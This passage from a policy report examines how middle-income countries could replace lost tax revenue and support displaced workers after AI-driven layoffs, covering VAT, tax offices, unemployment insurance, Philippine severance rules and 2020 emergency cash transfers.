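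Richer households do more of their shopping in modern stores, and the share of spending that goes to informal sellers is about 10 percentage points lower for each doubling of household income. In a typical country in the sample, a uniform tax on formal purchases therefore takes more than twice as large a share of income from the richest tenth of households as from the poorest tenth.

Stalls that don't pay VAT can still raise their prices when it goes up, so Bachas and colleagues measured how much they do. When Mexico raised VAT in its border areas from 11% to 16% in 2014, modern stores there passed on 75% of the increase and traditional ones 16%. When the researchers applied those figures to every country, the richest tenth still paid an effective rate 70% higher than the poorest tenth. The sample includes few Asian countries, because most surveys there don't record where people shop, so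 the result is less certain for Indonesia or the Philippines.

The same pattern automatically gives displaced workers some tax relief. A clerk whose income falls by 60% would probably move about 13 percentage points of her spending to informal sellers. If she previously did 60% of her shopping in taxed stores, her effective tax rate would fall from 8% to about 6.2%. Across 2 million people, the government would lose only about $0.13 billion a year more than calculated earlier.

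Most developing countries also tax food at a lower rate or not at all. Bachas and colleagues found that this does little for the poor in low-income countries, who buy much of their food from stalls or grow it, but helps the poor moderately in upper-middle-income countries. If an upper-middle-income country taxed food to replace revenue lost in an AI shock, it would raise money from supermarket shoppers, some of whom would be poor.

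Raising company tax is another option. Basri and colleagues used a change in Indonesia's rates to estimate that when the share of profit a firm keeps after tax falls by 1%, the taxable profit it reports falls by about 0.58% (an elasticity of 0.579). If the invented country got 18% of its revenue from company tax and raised the rate from 25% to 30%, reported profits would fall by about 4% and company tax revenue would rise by about 15%, or $3 billion, which nearly covers the moderate loss. But the estimate comes from medium-sized firms, because the tax authority couldn't share data on the 200 largest companies or on foreign ones without identifying them. Large multinationals could probably move more of their profit abroad.

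### Better tax offices

Governments can also collect more at existing rates by raising compliance, the c in the formula. Indonesia did this on a large scale by moving about 330 of the largest firms in each of 13 regions into special tax offices for medium-sized taxpayers in 2007. The law and the firms' obligations stayed the same, but the new offices had four to five times as many staff per firm.

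Basri and colleagues compared these firms with similar ones that stayed in the ordinary offices, weighted to match the moved firms' income and tax paid in 2005. The two groups had been on similar paths before the move. In 2007 the moved firms paid 64% more tax than they otherwise would have, and by 2011 they paid 127% more. VAT rose most. The extra cost of running the offices they moved to was about 1.5% of the extra revenue. To get the same increase in company tax from rates alone, the government would have had to raise the top rate on every firm by 8 percentage points.

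The firms also reported higher sales, higher costs and more permanent employees, which suggests they had been keeping part of their business off the books. In the ordinary offices, staff concentrated on the biggest firms, so a firm that grew attracted more attention. The new offices had enough staff to watch all their firms about equally.

This is strong evidence that more staff can raise tax revenue, but it doesn't show that they can do so in time for a sudden shock. Indonesia began the wider reform in 2002, after the Asian financial crisis, with a central computer system. It piloted the new offices in six regions from 2004 and opened the rest in 2007. The effect on tax paid and reported income was 1.5 to 2.5 times larger after six years than after two. A government that began such a reform when the layoffs started would get most of the benefit after the invented country's shock was over,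 and would have to borrow or cut spending until then. Countries that already have such offices could move faster by adding staff.

The offices also raised a modest total. Basri and colleagues estimate it at $4 billion or more over six years, or about $0.7 billion a year, which is a fifth of what the moderate shock costs the invented country. Indonesia's tax revenue did not rise as a share of GDP, either. Basri and colleagues give 14.9% for 2005, and Ratri reports 11.8% for 2024. The two figures come from different databases and may not count the same taxes, but the new offices clearly didn't turn Indonesia into a high-tax country.

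The OECD's work on hard-to-tax sectors suggests that governments would raise little revenue for the effort of taxing displaced workers who move into informal work. In the Asian countries it covers, informal work provides about two-thirds of jobs but only 25% to 30% of GDP, and several studies found that drives to register small businesses raised too little revenue to justify their cost. Brazil's simplified tax scheme for small firms encouraged them to register but lost money overall, because it also cut taxes for firms that were already paying. If the invented country registered all 2 million displaced workers, charged them 15% and collected it on 30% of their income, the most that the Pakistani estimate implies, it would raise about $0.3 billion before costs.

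Some of these people already pay VAT indirectly. A woman who sells meals from a stall pays VAT on cooking gas and oil she buys from registered suppliers, and she can't claim it back because she isn't registered. Some governments deliberately charge higher rates on goods that informal businesses use heavily. Doing this would raise more revenue from displaced workers, but most of it would come from people who earn very little.

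### AI in tax offices

AI could help governments collect taxes, replacing some of the revenue they lose when it displaces workers. The results so far depend heavily on how good the tax office's records are.

In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues found in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that the algorithm's audits uncovered 89% less evasion than the inspectors'. Inspectors were also 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits. The researchers estimate that a machine-learning system would have uncovered only moderately more evasion. Inspectors probably know things about local businesses that don't appear in any database.

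Italy has far better data. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used the tax returns of all Italian sole proprietors and past audit results. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones chosen by machine learning would increase detected evasion by as much as 39%.

Senegal's algorithm was a transparent scoring rule, much simpler than the AI systems of 2026, which can read invoices, contracts and bank records in bulk. One of these systems might well have done better, but it would still have needed records to read. *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration*, Siwale's guide for policymakers in developing countries, includes reliable data and rules for using AI among the things to establish first.

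VAT is probably where AI can help soonest, because each sale between registered firms should leave two matching records, the seller's and the buyer's. Indonesian officials were still checking these by hand in 2011. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026), an OECD official said in June 2026 that some tax authorities had used AI to cut the time spent tracking VAT non-compliance from nine months to three. She gave no figure for revenue. In Pakistan, fake firms known as invoice mills sell VAT invoices to other firms, and these invoices account for about 40% of the refunds that exporters wrongly claim. Software that spotted the mills quickly could stop the refunds before the government paid them, although the mills could also use AI to make their paperwork more convincing.

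Several other projects have not yet produced revenue figures. The World Bank (2025) reports that a prototype in Georgia that chooses firms to audit has reached a promising accuracy rate. The IGC's *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning* describes a randomised trial in Paraguay of software that predicts which importers are evading tax. The trial is due to finish in September 2026.

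Property tax is attractive in an AI shock because buildings remain when jobs disappear. Governments in poorer countries often collect little of it, partly because valuing every building is slow and expensive. J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, reports on an AI system for valuing property in Senegal. Researchers estimate it would cost about a tenth as much as manual valuation and raise more than twice the revenue if everyone paid. Actual revenue would be lower because some people would not pay. The system also sometimes overvalued the cheapest homes, so officials would need to check its valuations before billing families who had just lost a wage.

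## Who unemployment insurance and severance pay reach

Unemployment insurance and severance pay are the main protections middle-income countries offer people who lose formal jobs. Both depend on employers' records, so they leave out informal workers, who are the majority. They also miss many formal workers, and they are least reliable when a whole industry cuts jobs at once.

### How many unemployed people receive a benefit

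The ILO estimates that 16.7% of the world's unemployed received a cash benefit in 2023. The rate in high-income countries was more than three times that in upper-middle-income countries, and in lower-middle-income countries almost nobody received one.

| Income group | Labour force that mandatory insurance covers in law, 2023 | Unemployed people receiving a benefit, 2015 | Unemployed people receiving a benefit, 2023 |
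|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Lower-middle | 24.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Upper-middle | 50.7% | 15.1% | 17.0% |
| High | 80.0% | 44.0% | 56.1% |

In upper-middle-income countries, the law covers half the labour force, but only one unemployed person in six receives unemployment benefits. Of the rest, some have contributed for too short a time, some have contracts the law excludes, and many have only ever worked informally. In Southern Asia, which includes India and its outsourcing industry, 0.4% of unemployed people receive benefits.

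These figures are an imperfect guide to what would happen after mass layoffs. The unemployed include school leavers who have never contributed, so someone who has just lost a formal job is more likely than average to qualify. But a laid-off clerk who starts selling food no longer counts as unemployed, and she usually gets no benefit. The high-income figure for 2023 is also somewhat inflated because it still reflects emergency schemes from the pandemic.

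Few governments have built lasting unemployment schemes in a crisis. The ILO reports that most emergency income support ended once unemployment returned to its earlier level, and that only five countries and territories, including Indonesia, have passed laws creating unemployment schemes since 2020. A government without a scheme when AI layoffs begin would probably have to improvise one.

### Pooled funds, savings accounts and severance

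In pooled unemployment insurance, all formal workers or their employers pay into one fund, and those who lose their jobs draw on it. The fund's yearly balance is

balance = c × W − N × r × w × m

where c is the contribution rate, W is total formal wages, N is the number of claimants, r is the share of pay the benefit replaces, w is the monthly wage and m is the number of months paid. A wave of layoffs lowers W and raises N at the same time.

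Suppose the invented country charges 1% of formal wages and pays half of the $750 monthly wage for six months, or $2,250 per claimant. In a normal year, 600,000 people claim. The table gives totals over two years, assuming jobs disappear at a steady rate and everyone laid off qualifies.

| $ billion over two years | No shock | Moderate shock | Severe shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
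| Benefits | 2.7 | 7.2 | 25.2 |
| Balance | +0.9 | −3.8 | −22.5 |

A fund could cover the moderate shock if it had saved a little over two years of contributions, or if the government lent it 0.6% of GDP. The severe shock would use up more than twelve years of contributions. Pooling works well when one industry collapses and the others keep contributing, but it gives less protection if AI removes clerical jobs from every industry.

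Chile and Jordan use individual savings accounts. Other people's claims can't empty a worker's account, and she keeps the money when she changes employer. But the balances are small. A worker who saves 3% of her pay has about one month's pay after three years. At the 1% rate in the pooled example, she would need 25 years to save the $2,250 that the fund pays each claimant. Some countries also let people withdraw the money for housing, education or health care, so their accounts may be empty when they are laid off. For this reason, Chile adds a solidarity component, which employers and the government finance. The ILO doesn't count individual accounts as social insurance because workers don't share the risk with one another.

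Severance is a lump sum that the employer owes a laid-off worker. It is the only protection in 80 of the 101 countries and territories that have no unemployment scheme. It is easy to run because the state needs no fund or list of claimants. If the average laid-off worker in the invented country were owed four months' pay, or $3,000, the moderate shock would cost employers $6 billion. They would save $18 billion a year in wages, so a profitable bank that replaced clerks with software would recover the cost in four months.

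An outsourcing firm that loses its main client has no wage savings to fund severance, because it loses the revenue along with the work. If the firm had revenue of $21,000 a year per worker, about the Philippine average, and kept a tenth as profit, $3,000 of severance per worker would equal 17 months of profit on each job. If several such firms closed in the same year, their workers could be left with claims against companies with no money to pay them. Costa Rica, Honduras, Panama and Peru reduce this risk by making employers pay into a separation fund in advance.

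### A laid-off call-centre agent in Manila

Suppose an agent in Manila earns 30,000 pesos a month (roughly $500) and has worked for the same firm for five years and seven months. If the firm dismisses her, what she receives depends on the reason it gives.

Article 298 of the Philippine Labor Code, which the law firm Alburo Law Offices reproduces, allows employers to dismiss workers when they install labour-saving devices. The employer must give the worker and the labour department one month's written notice and pay the worker at least one month's pay for each year of service. A fraction of six months or more counts as a full year, so the agent is credited with six years and is owed 180,000 pesos. Nicolas and De Vega Law Offices' *How much is separation pay for automated labor-saving devices?* (2026) confirms that the higher rate applies to workers replaced by machines.

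The rate falls to half a month's pay per year of service if the firm says it is cutting staff to prevent losses, or if it closes without serious losses. A firm that closes because of serious losses owes nothing. An employer therefore has a reason to describe an AI layoff as a way to prevent losses. The law generally requires good faith, fair selection and proof that layoffs were a last resort (Pomoy and Consignado 2025, *Employment 2025*). A worker can contest the employer's reason, but she would need money to live on while she waits for a ruling.

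The agent can also claim from the Social Security System (SSS), the state insurer for private-sector workers. SSS's *Unemployment Benefit* lists labour-saving devices and redundancy among the valid causes of job loss. A claimant needs at least 36 monthly contributions, 12 of them in the 18 months before she lost her job. The benefit is two months' payments at half of her average monthly salary credit, the figure on which her contributions are based, paid as a lump sum. According to *Unemployment Insurance in the Philippines*, the maximum is 20,000 pesos, two-thirds of what this agent earned in a month.

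The table combines severance and the SSS benefit. The second worker has been in her first formal job for eight months.

| Reason for the layoff | Five years and seven months | Eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-saving devices or redundancy | 200,000 pesos | 30,000 pesos |
| Cuts to prevent losses | 110,000 pesos | 30,000 pesos |
| Closure after serious losses | 20,000 pesos | 0 |

The experienced agent could receive nearly seven months' pay or less than one month's. The new hire has too few contributions for the SSS benefit, and many call-centre workers are in her position because staff turnover is high.

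To claim the SSS benefit, the agent needs a certificate from the labour department showing that she lost her job involuntarily. She then files online or at a branch within a year. If 420,000 agents lost their jobs, as in the earlier example of American restrictions, the department would have to issue 7,000 certificates every working day for about three months. Alburo Law Offices also quotes a rule that nobody can claim more than once in three years, so an agent who found another call-centre job and lost it a year later would get nothing more from SSS.

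The cost would be a smaller problem for SSS than the paperwork. Paying all 420,000 workers the maximum benefit would cost 8.4 billion pesos, or about $140 million. Full-rate severance would cost their employers 37.8 billion pesos, assuming an average of three years' service. The insurance is affordable mainly because it pays so little. It has no contribution of its own, so the benefit comes out of the same fund as pensions.

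Some workers may never become eligible to claim. Ayeng (2026), in *BPO Workers Threaten National Work Stoppage Over AI Job Displacement Concerns*, reports that account closures and restructuring at the outsourcing firm TaskUs affected more than 1,000 regular employees. A workers' group, BPO Employees Solidarity, alleges forced redeployment, pay cuts and possible abuse of "floating status", in which workers remain employed but have no assignment and usually no pay. Floating workers haven't been dismissed, so they can't claim severance or the SSS benefit, and they normally lose the right to both if they resign. The group also wants foreign clients to share liability for violations of outsourced workers' rights. Shared liability would matter most when a client cancels a contract and leaves a local firm to pay the severance.

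According to Newsbytes.PH's *Tulfo seeks six-month notice, reskilling before AI-related layoffs* (2026), a bill proposed by Senator Erwin Tulfo would make employers retrain workers before dismissing them because of AI, give them six months' notice and pay more severance. Five extra months of notice would be worth 150,000 pesos to the agent, almost as much as her severance. But the bill can only help workers whose employer still has money, and it might discourage hiring by making dismissal more expensive. The present rules haven't been tested in mass layoffs yet.

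A freelance bookkeeper in the same city also earns 30,000 pesos a month, but from several small shops that pay her in cash. When the shops switch to AI software, she loses all her income. She has no employer to owe her severance, and the SSS benefit is only for employees. She is excluded because she lacks a registered employer, a dismissal date and a certificate, not because of her occupation, since SSS also covers domestic workers and Filipinos employed overseas.

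Emergency aid based on insurance records could miss both women. In October 2026 the government offered up to 8,000 pesos to SSS members with monthly salary credits of 10,000 pesos or less (Villamente, 2026, *SSS Members to Receive Up to P8,000 in UPLIFT Aid*). The agent's old salary would put her over the limit even after she stopped receiving it, and the bookkeeper may not be a member at all. Cash transfers that don't depend on contributions could reach the bookkeeper more easily.

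### Does informal work make insurance unaffordable?

Economists have long worried that unemployment insurance is too expensive in countries with many informal jobs. A laid-off worker can collect the benefit while working informally without officials noticing, so she has a reason to delay going back to a formal job.

Brazil pays laid-off formal workers a monthly benefit for a few months, and the number of payments depends on how long they have worked formally. *Informal Labor and the Efficiency Cost of Social Programs* (2021), by François Gerard and Gustavo Gonzaga, uses administrative records to study what happened when workers could claim for longer. Those workers returned to formal jobs later, but the efficiency cost, the part of the extra spending that came from changes in behaviour, was fairly low. Most claimants would have had no formal job when the extra payments fell due even without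 changing their behaviour, so the government would have paid them anyway.

When formal jobs are scarce, a smaller share of the payments from a benefit extension results from changed behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government adds two months of benefit for 100 claimants. In a country where formal work is hard to find, 80 of them would still be without it in the first extra month and 75 in the second even without the extension, which makes 155 payments. If the extension causes 10 more people to stay out of formal work each month, the total rises to 175, and 11% of the payments result from changed behaviour. In a country where formal work is easier to find and only 40 and 30 would still be without it, the same response raises the total from 70 to 90, and the share is 22%.

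The worry about informality is therefore partly right. Some claimants do delay formal work, and some of the money goes to people who already have informal earnings. An employer and a worker can also fake a layoff so that she collects the benefit while still working off the books. But the larger expense arises because formal jobs are so hard to find that most people claim for as long as they can. An AI shock would make those jobs scarcer. The efficiency cost per claimant might then fall, since there would be fewer formal jobs to delay taking, while the total bill rose sharply.

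Brazil's result also concerns only people who had formal jobs. It supports paying them benefits for longer, but it doesn't show how to insure people who never had a contract.

### Insurance and robots in the United States

There is some evidence that unemployment insurance softens the effects of automation, but it comes from a rich country. *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (Brollo 2024), an IMF working paper, compared American commuting zones between 2000 and 2007, measuring each zone's exposure to industrial robots by a method similar to Faber's in Mexico. American states set their own limits on unemployment benefits, so the paper could compare zones in the more generous half of states with those in the less generous half.

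One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.6 percentage points and average hourly wages by about 0.8%. In states with more generous unemployment insurance, employment fell just as much, but wages fell about two-thirds less, mainly because workers without a college degree lost less. Brollo suggests that workers who had more time to search found jobs that suited them better.

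Another possible explanation is that generous benefits led the lowest-paid workers to drop out, which would raise the average wage of those who remained. Brollo argues against this because employment didn't fall further in the generous states. Those states may still have differed in other ways that protected wages. Insurance didn't prevent the small rise in poverty either, but that rise disappeared in states with more generous cash assistance for poor families.

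The finding on wages probably doesn't carry over to Manila. American states typically replace about half of a worker's pay for at most 26 to 30 weeks, and Brollo compared more generous insurance with less generous insurance. A Filipino agent who receives 20,000 pesos can search for a few weeks before she has to take whatever work she can find. The ILO cites research showing that benefits let people put off taking an informal or insecure job, but the benefits have to last long enough.

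CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports on a US Senate bill that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. That trigger would work badly in a middle-income country, where informal work keeps the jobless rate down.

### What retraining has achieved

*Philippines Pushes Reskilling Amid AI Job Loss Threat* (Ayeng, 2026) describes training as the Philippine government's answer to AI job losses. Trials of training in developing countries have mostly been disappointing.

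The World Bank economist David McKenzie reviewed evaluations of job programs, including vocational training, in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017). Many of the evaluations found no significant effect on employment or earnings, and for every 100 people offered vocational training, only two or three found a job they wouldn't have found anyway. In one of the largest trials, McKenzie and his colleagues randomly offered training places to about 5,900 unemployed applicants in Turkey, an upper-middle-income country. The average effect on employment was close to zero. Trainees got somewhat better jobs in the first year, but that advantage had disappeared after three years.

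In the invented country, a $1,000 course for each of the 2 million people who lose their jobs in the moderate shock would cost $2 billion, close to 2% of tax revenue. If 2.5 in every 100 trainees found work because of the course, that would mean 50,000 jobs at a cost of $40,000 each, more than four years of a formal worker's pay. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the trials compare trainees with similar people who weren't trained. If vacancies are limited, a trainee may take a job that someone else would have got.

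Newer work is a little more encouraging. Eliana Carranza and McKenzie, in *Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries* (2024), accept that the early programmes had small effects but think governments can do better by designing courses around skills employers are short of. An AI shock makes that difficult, because employers' needs could change before a course ends. The World Bank's *Adapting Jobs Policies and Programs in the Face of Accelerated Technological Change* (2020) describes projects that taught women to code in Nairobi, Medellín and Peshawar, and another in Pakistan that aimed to create outsourcing jobs for young people. Both were reasonable choices at the time, but coding and outsourced services are now among the kinds of work most exposed to AI.

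Most of the trials also enrolled young people with little work experience. Training could do more for laid-off office workers, but they would still need employers who were hiring.

### Benefits that don't depend on an employer

One way to keep insurance from failing when a job disappears is to separate it from the job. The Center for Global Development argues that health cover, pensions and unemployment support should follow workers between employers and into self-employment, and be funded by broad taxes. People could then change jobs with less risk. The unions, insured workers and officials who benefit from the present arrangement would probably resist the change.

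Abolishing social security contributions would also be expensive. If the invented country got as large a share of its tax revenue from them as Latin America does, it would lose $17 billion, or 2.9% of GDP. That is about 1.6 times what Sri Lanka raised from its VAT reform, and replacing it would only pay for the benefits that insured workers already have. A government could make the change gradually, but not in the middle of a shock that was also shrinking its revenue.

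The ILO would keep contributions and add public money for people who can't afford them. Its *Universal social protection in changing labour markets* (2026) calls for cover for workers in every type of employment. Disability Insider's *ILO urges stronger social protection amid shifting world of work* (2026) reports that the plan combines contributions and progressive taxes with subsidies, and that countries with too little fiscal capacity would need international help. Paying a 1% unemployment insurance contribution on the earnings of the invented country's 25 million informal workers would cost $0.9 billion a year, which would fund half pay for six months for only a million of them.

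Officials would struggle to identify the million who had lost work. When a street vendor's sales fall, perhaps by half or perhaps only for a month, there is no employer to report it. If officials couldn't tell who had lost work and all 25 million claimed, the same benefit would cost $22.5 billion, or 21% of tax revenue. Pensions and health cover are easier to provide without going through an employer, because officials can check someone's age and a clinic can confirm an illness. To help informal workers through a sudden loss of income, a government usually has to pay people because they are poor or on a register, without checking whether they have lost a job.

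## How fast governments can pay people outside the formal system

In March 2020, lockdowns stopped millions of informal workers in middle-income countries from earning. Most had no unemployment insurance, so governments paid them from general revenue. The speed of those payments is the best evidence of how fast a state could pay people outside the formal system after AI layoffs. Some governments paid tens of millions of people within a month. Peru's government had the money but had paid out less than half of it six months later.

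### Four countries in 2020

Brazil's Congress created the Auxílio Emergencial (emergency aid) in six days by adding it to a bill pending since 2017. The first payments came 27 days after the first social distancing measure, the sixth-fastest response among 85 programmes in 53 countries, according to the World Bank review *Auxílio Emergencial* (Morgandi, Falcão and colleagues, 2021). The federal audit court (TCU) counted 50.2 million recipients in April alone in its *Relatório de Acompanhamento do Auxílio Emergencial* (2020).

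Colombia set up Ingreso Solidario (solidarity income) for poor and vulnerable households that received nothing from its other cash programmes. *Impactos del programa Ingreso Solidario frente a la crisis del COVID-19* (Gallego, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) describes how officials built it. India paid women through existing basic bank accounts, and BehanBox's *Government Data Shows Inconsistencies In Covid Lockdown Payments To Women* gives the official totals. Peru created several grants one after another, and *Peru's Social Policy Response to Covid-19* (Olivera, 2021) reviews them.

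| | Announced or passed | Recipients | Amount | Cost (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30 March | 50.2 million people in April, 68 million in all | $115 a month, double for single mothers | About 4 in 2020 |
| Colombia | 4 April | 1.2 million households by 22 April, 2.4 million by June | $43 a month per household | 0.5 in the first year |
| India | 26 March | About 200 million women in the first month | About $7 a month for three months | About 0.15 |
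| Peru | 16 March | 5.1 million households by 15 June | $223 per household | About 1 by late September |

How fast governments paid had little to do with how much they spent. India made tiny payments quickly, while Peru was slower despite having one of the largest relief plans in Latin America. Every government had to find people, check that they qualified, set up a way to pay them, deliver the money and deal with complaints. Each was quick at the steps for which it already had records or bank accounts.

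### Finding people

Governments first paid people who were already on a benefit list. Colombia began sending a payment called the VAT Compensation to a million poor households on 31 March 2020, a week after the national lockdown began. Congress had approved the programme in December 2019, and the households already received other benefits, so officials had their names and a way to pay them.

Ingreso Solidario was harder because it was for households outside those programmes. Officials used Sisbén, a register that scores households by their living conditions. Surveyors had gone door to door to update it between December 2017 and December 2019, and much of the data was only months old when the pandemic arrived. The government picked the households and notified them by text message, so nobody had to apply.

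Brazil used both existing welfare lists and new applications. Officials automatically enrolled 19.5 million people from Bolsa Família and 10.5 million others from Cadastro Único, the national register of low-income families. The other 38.2 million recipients, more than half the total, were not enrolled in the welfare system and qualified through a phone app. The state bank Caixa built the app in six days, and phone companies let people use it without paying for data.

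People without a suitable phone had few alternatives. About a fifth of Brazilians were digitally excluded in 2019, and anyone who wasn't on the register had to use the app. Post offices began helping the most vulnerable to apply in June, two months after the launch, and registered only 14,554 people before applications closed. Municipal welfare offices normally help people apply, but the federal government left them out, partly to avoid crowds.

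Peru had no up-to-date national register. The central bank, BCRP, divides the government's response into an early phase aimed at particular groups and a later one that prioritized coverage. The early phase went fairly well, at least for poor urban households. Payments to them began on 23 March, and about 2.5 million of the intended 2.7 million had been paid by mid-June. Households that weren't on a list of the poor waited much longer. According to *President Vizcarra*, from the state news agency Andina, the president announced on 23 April a Universal Family Bonus to cover 75% of households. On 19 May he promised that all 6.8 million would be paid by 15 June, but on 15 June Andina put the number paid at 5.1 million. By 26 June it had reached 5.3 million, and the government had raised its target to 7.5 million.

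Displaced office workers would be easier to find than informal workers. They would seldom be on a register of the poor, but they would be in payroll records, and most would have a phone and a bank account.

### Checking who qualifies

Brazil checked every application against other government records. Dataprev, the state company that handles social security data, started with 17 databases and was using more than 40 by 2021. It could easily confirm that an applicant had no pension, government salary or other benefit. Employers are slow to report when a job ends, a problem that would recur after mass layoffs, so the system treated someone as employed only if the records also showed recent pay.

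The income test was less suited to a sudden shock. It excluded anyone who had declared more than R$28,560 (about $5,460) in the previous tax year, however little they were earning by then. Under that rule, every formal worker in the invented country, where formal workers earn $9,000, would have to wait until the next tax return to qualify.

According to TCU's *Review of the emergency relief inspection*, there were no reliable data on informal workers' income or on who lived with whom, so officials had to accept what applicants declared. They could check whether a street vendor had a formal job, but not whether she had lost her customers. This mattered less during a lockdown, when it was reasonable to assume that most vendors had lost theirs.

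Colombia relied on Sisbén scores, which described households before the crisis, instead of self-declaration. Gallego and colleagues surveyed households close to the cutoff and found that 38% had less income per person in June 2020 than in February. The scores predated these losses, so officials could not use them to tell which households needed help. The researchers still prefer registers checked against other data to self-declaration, because officials struggle to verify what people declare in a crisis.

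Peru's Universal Family Bonus used formal records to exclude people. According to La Cámara's *Perú es uno de los países que más subsidios monetarios ha entregado*, a household qualified only if it had received no earlier grant and no member was on a public or private payroll, with some exceptions such as pensioners. This rule treated everyone outside the formal system as needing help. It would cover a laid-off clerk who lives alone, but not one whose husband still has a formal job.

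### Opening accounts and getting cash out

Colombia paid people in stages. Banks identified the households that already had an account, and 1.16 million of them had been paid by 22 April. The government then sent the remaining names to mobile phone companies, which matched them to customers and texted those customers a link for opening a simple account. People without an internet connection could open one through the phone's menu. A third stage targeted 360,000 households in 178 remote municipalities that earlier messages hadn't reached.

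Brazil's Caixa opened free digital savings accounts for recipients. To prevent queues, it made most of them wait before withdrawing cash. Caixa later paid other benefits through the same accounts, which had more than 100 million holders within nine months.

India began opening Jan Dhan bank accounts in 2014, so in April 2020 it could pay about 200 million women without registering anyone. But Business Standard's *More welfare failures* reported that by 20 May, after two instalments, fewer than half had withdrawn the money. Some women may have chosen to save it, but others couldn't have known it was there. Down To Earth's *COVID-19 relief didn't reach Jan Dhan a/cs of many women* describes a survey in Telangana in which 40.2% of women didn't know whether their account still worked.

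Women who wanted the cash needed somewhere to collect it. The World Bank's *In India's villages, women SHG members provide vital banking services* (2020) describes Bandhini Kumari, who ran a village banking stall in Bihar and served 50 to 80 people a day. In Peru, where only 42.6% of people aged 15 and over had an account in 2017, many recipients stood in long queues at banks.

In Colombia, the switch to mobile money caused problems. Londoño-Vélez and Querubín, in *The Impact of Emergency Cash Assistance in a Pandemic*, studied the VAT Compensation, which about a third of the households in their sample received by phone in April and nearly three-fifths in May. About a fifth of respondents reported delays or difficulties, which were twice as common with mobile money as with cash. More than half shared their phone, and accounts often froze when someone tried to change the number. None of the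 recipients interviewed had used the money on their phone to buy goods other than call credit, and they went out to withdraw it as cash as soon as they could.

A basic income trial in Kenya paid people through M-Pesa, a mobile money service, and 96% of households had a mobile money account before the pandemic. Recipients could buy what they needed electronically. To use digital payments in a crisis, a government needs people to have accounts and shops to accept them.

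### Handling complaints

In Brazil, people who were refused emergency aid could challenge the decision in the app, which corrected small errors such as an out-of-date record. For harder cases they needed a public defender or a court, and more than 225,000 people had taken the government to court by July 2020. ITS Rio's *Brazil's "Auxílio Emergencial" & "Caixa Tem" apps* (2020) reports that outdated identity records caused several of the refusals. Derechos Digitales' *Emergency Aid in Brazil* (2022) lists limited access to justice as an obstacle, along with missing documents, lack of internet access and errors in the registers.

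Indian officials would have had trouble answering a complaint. When an activist asked the State Bank of India about the payments it had routed, the bank replied that it did not have account numbers, transfer status or place of residence for the recipients. Another government data set lacked the district of residence for 12.5% of the recipients.

People the government never found may have no decision to appeal. The Christian Science Monitor's *'We're invisible'* describes Mr Arias, a Peruvian informal worker who used to earn about $14 a day. He went back to work on the street after six weeks, and more than three months into the lockdown he had received neither cash nor food.

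### Missing the needy and paying the ineligible

Any scheme that selects recipients makes two kinds of mistake. An exclusion error leaves out someone who qualifies, and an inclusion error pays someone who doesn't. The rates are

exclusion error = eligible people not paid / all eligible people

inclusion error = ineligible people paid / all people paid

Brazil's audit court, TCU, estimated in *Emergency Aid processing has undue inclusion and exclusion of individuals* that 3.3 million eligible people were missing out and that 7.3 million people might be receiving money without being entitled to it. In its final review, the court estimated that 7.4 million of 68 million recipients were wrongly paid, an inclusion error of 11%. It also estimated from household surveys that 60.5 million people were eligible, which implies an exclusion error of about 5%. Wrong payments, including extra shares paid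 to people who claimed to be single mothers, came to R$45.7 billion, or 14% of the R$330 billion spent.

These rates are low for a programme that started from nothing in April, partly because the rules were generous. With a tighter income limit, officials would have had to distinguish more finely between people whose earnings they couldn't see.

Stricter checks reduced payments to ineligible people but risked excluding eligible ones. In October 2020 Brazil began to recheck eligibility every month, and the first round removed 591,000 people, saving more than R$700 million. Morgandi and colleagues warn that some later checks relied on ambiguous records and wrongly excluded people. They also want auditors to give as much attention to people left out as to people wrongly paid. The accounts record overpayments as losses but count money withheld from eligible people as savings.

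India avoided this kind of checking, but its list left out many poor women. National Herald's *Yale study finds a majority of India's poor women likely to miss* reports that 326 million women lived below the poverty line, while women held only 205 million Jan Dhan accounts. Even if every account holder had been poor, 37% of poor women would have received nothing. Many account holders weren't poor, so the researchers estimated that more than half of poor women missed out. Their estimate relied on a 2018 survey, according to FinDev Gateway's *A Majority of India's Poor Women May Miss COVID-19 PMJDY Cash Transfers* (2020), so account ownership may have risen by the time the money went out.

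Togo, then a low-income country, had no national register of the poor. Its Novissi programme let people sign up by dialling a code on a basic phone. When the programme expanded to rural areas, Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues helped to select recipients by using satellite images to find the poorest areas and machine learning to predict from people's phone use who was poorest. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) estimates that this method made 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the alternatives the government had considered, which selected people by area. It also estimates that the method made 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than a full social register would have made.

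Phone data are a good substitute for a missing register, but they predict who is poor rather than who has recently lost a job. A clerk who lost her job last month may keep the same phone, contacts and calling habits for some time, so the method could easily miss her.

### What the payments did for households

Londoño-Vélez and Querubín used phone interviews with 2,052 very poor households. Colombia's planning department had randomly chosen which of them would receive the VAT Compensation, worth $19 every five to eight weeks. After two payments, recipients were 4.4 percentage points more likely to have bought food in the past week and 3.3 points less likely to have sold belongings, which 21.3% of the other households had done. The researchers found no clear effect on hunger. They call the effects positive but modest, as one would expect from less than 18 cents per adult per day.

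Ingreso Solidario paid more and reached households with incomes closer to those of many office workers. *Re-thinking Social Protection* (Vera-Cossio, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) compared households just below the eligibility cutoff, at about the 40th percentile of income, with households just above it. Eligible households had 26% more income per person and were slightly less likely to have overdue bills. They spent about 13% more on non-food items, though that estimate is imprecise. Their food spending, schooling and use of health care didn't change on average, and they didn't work less.

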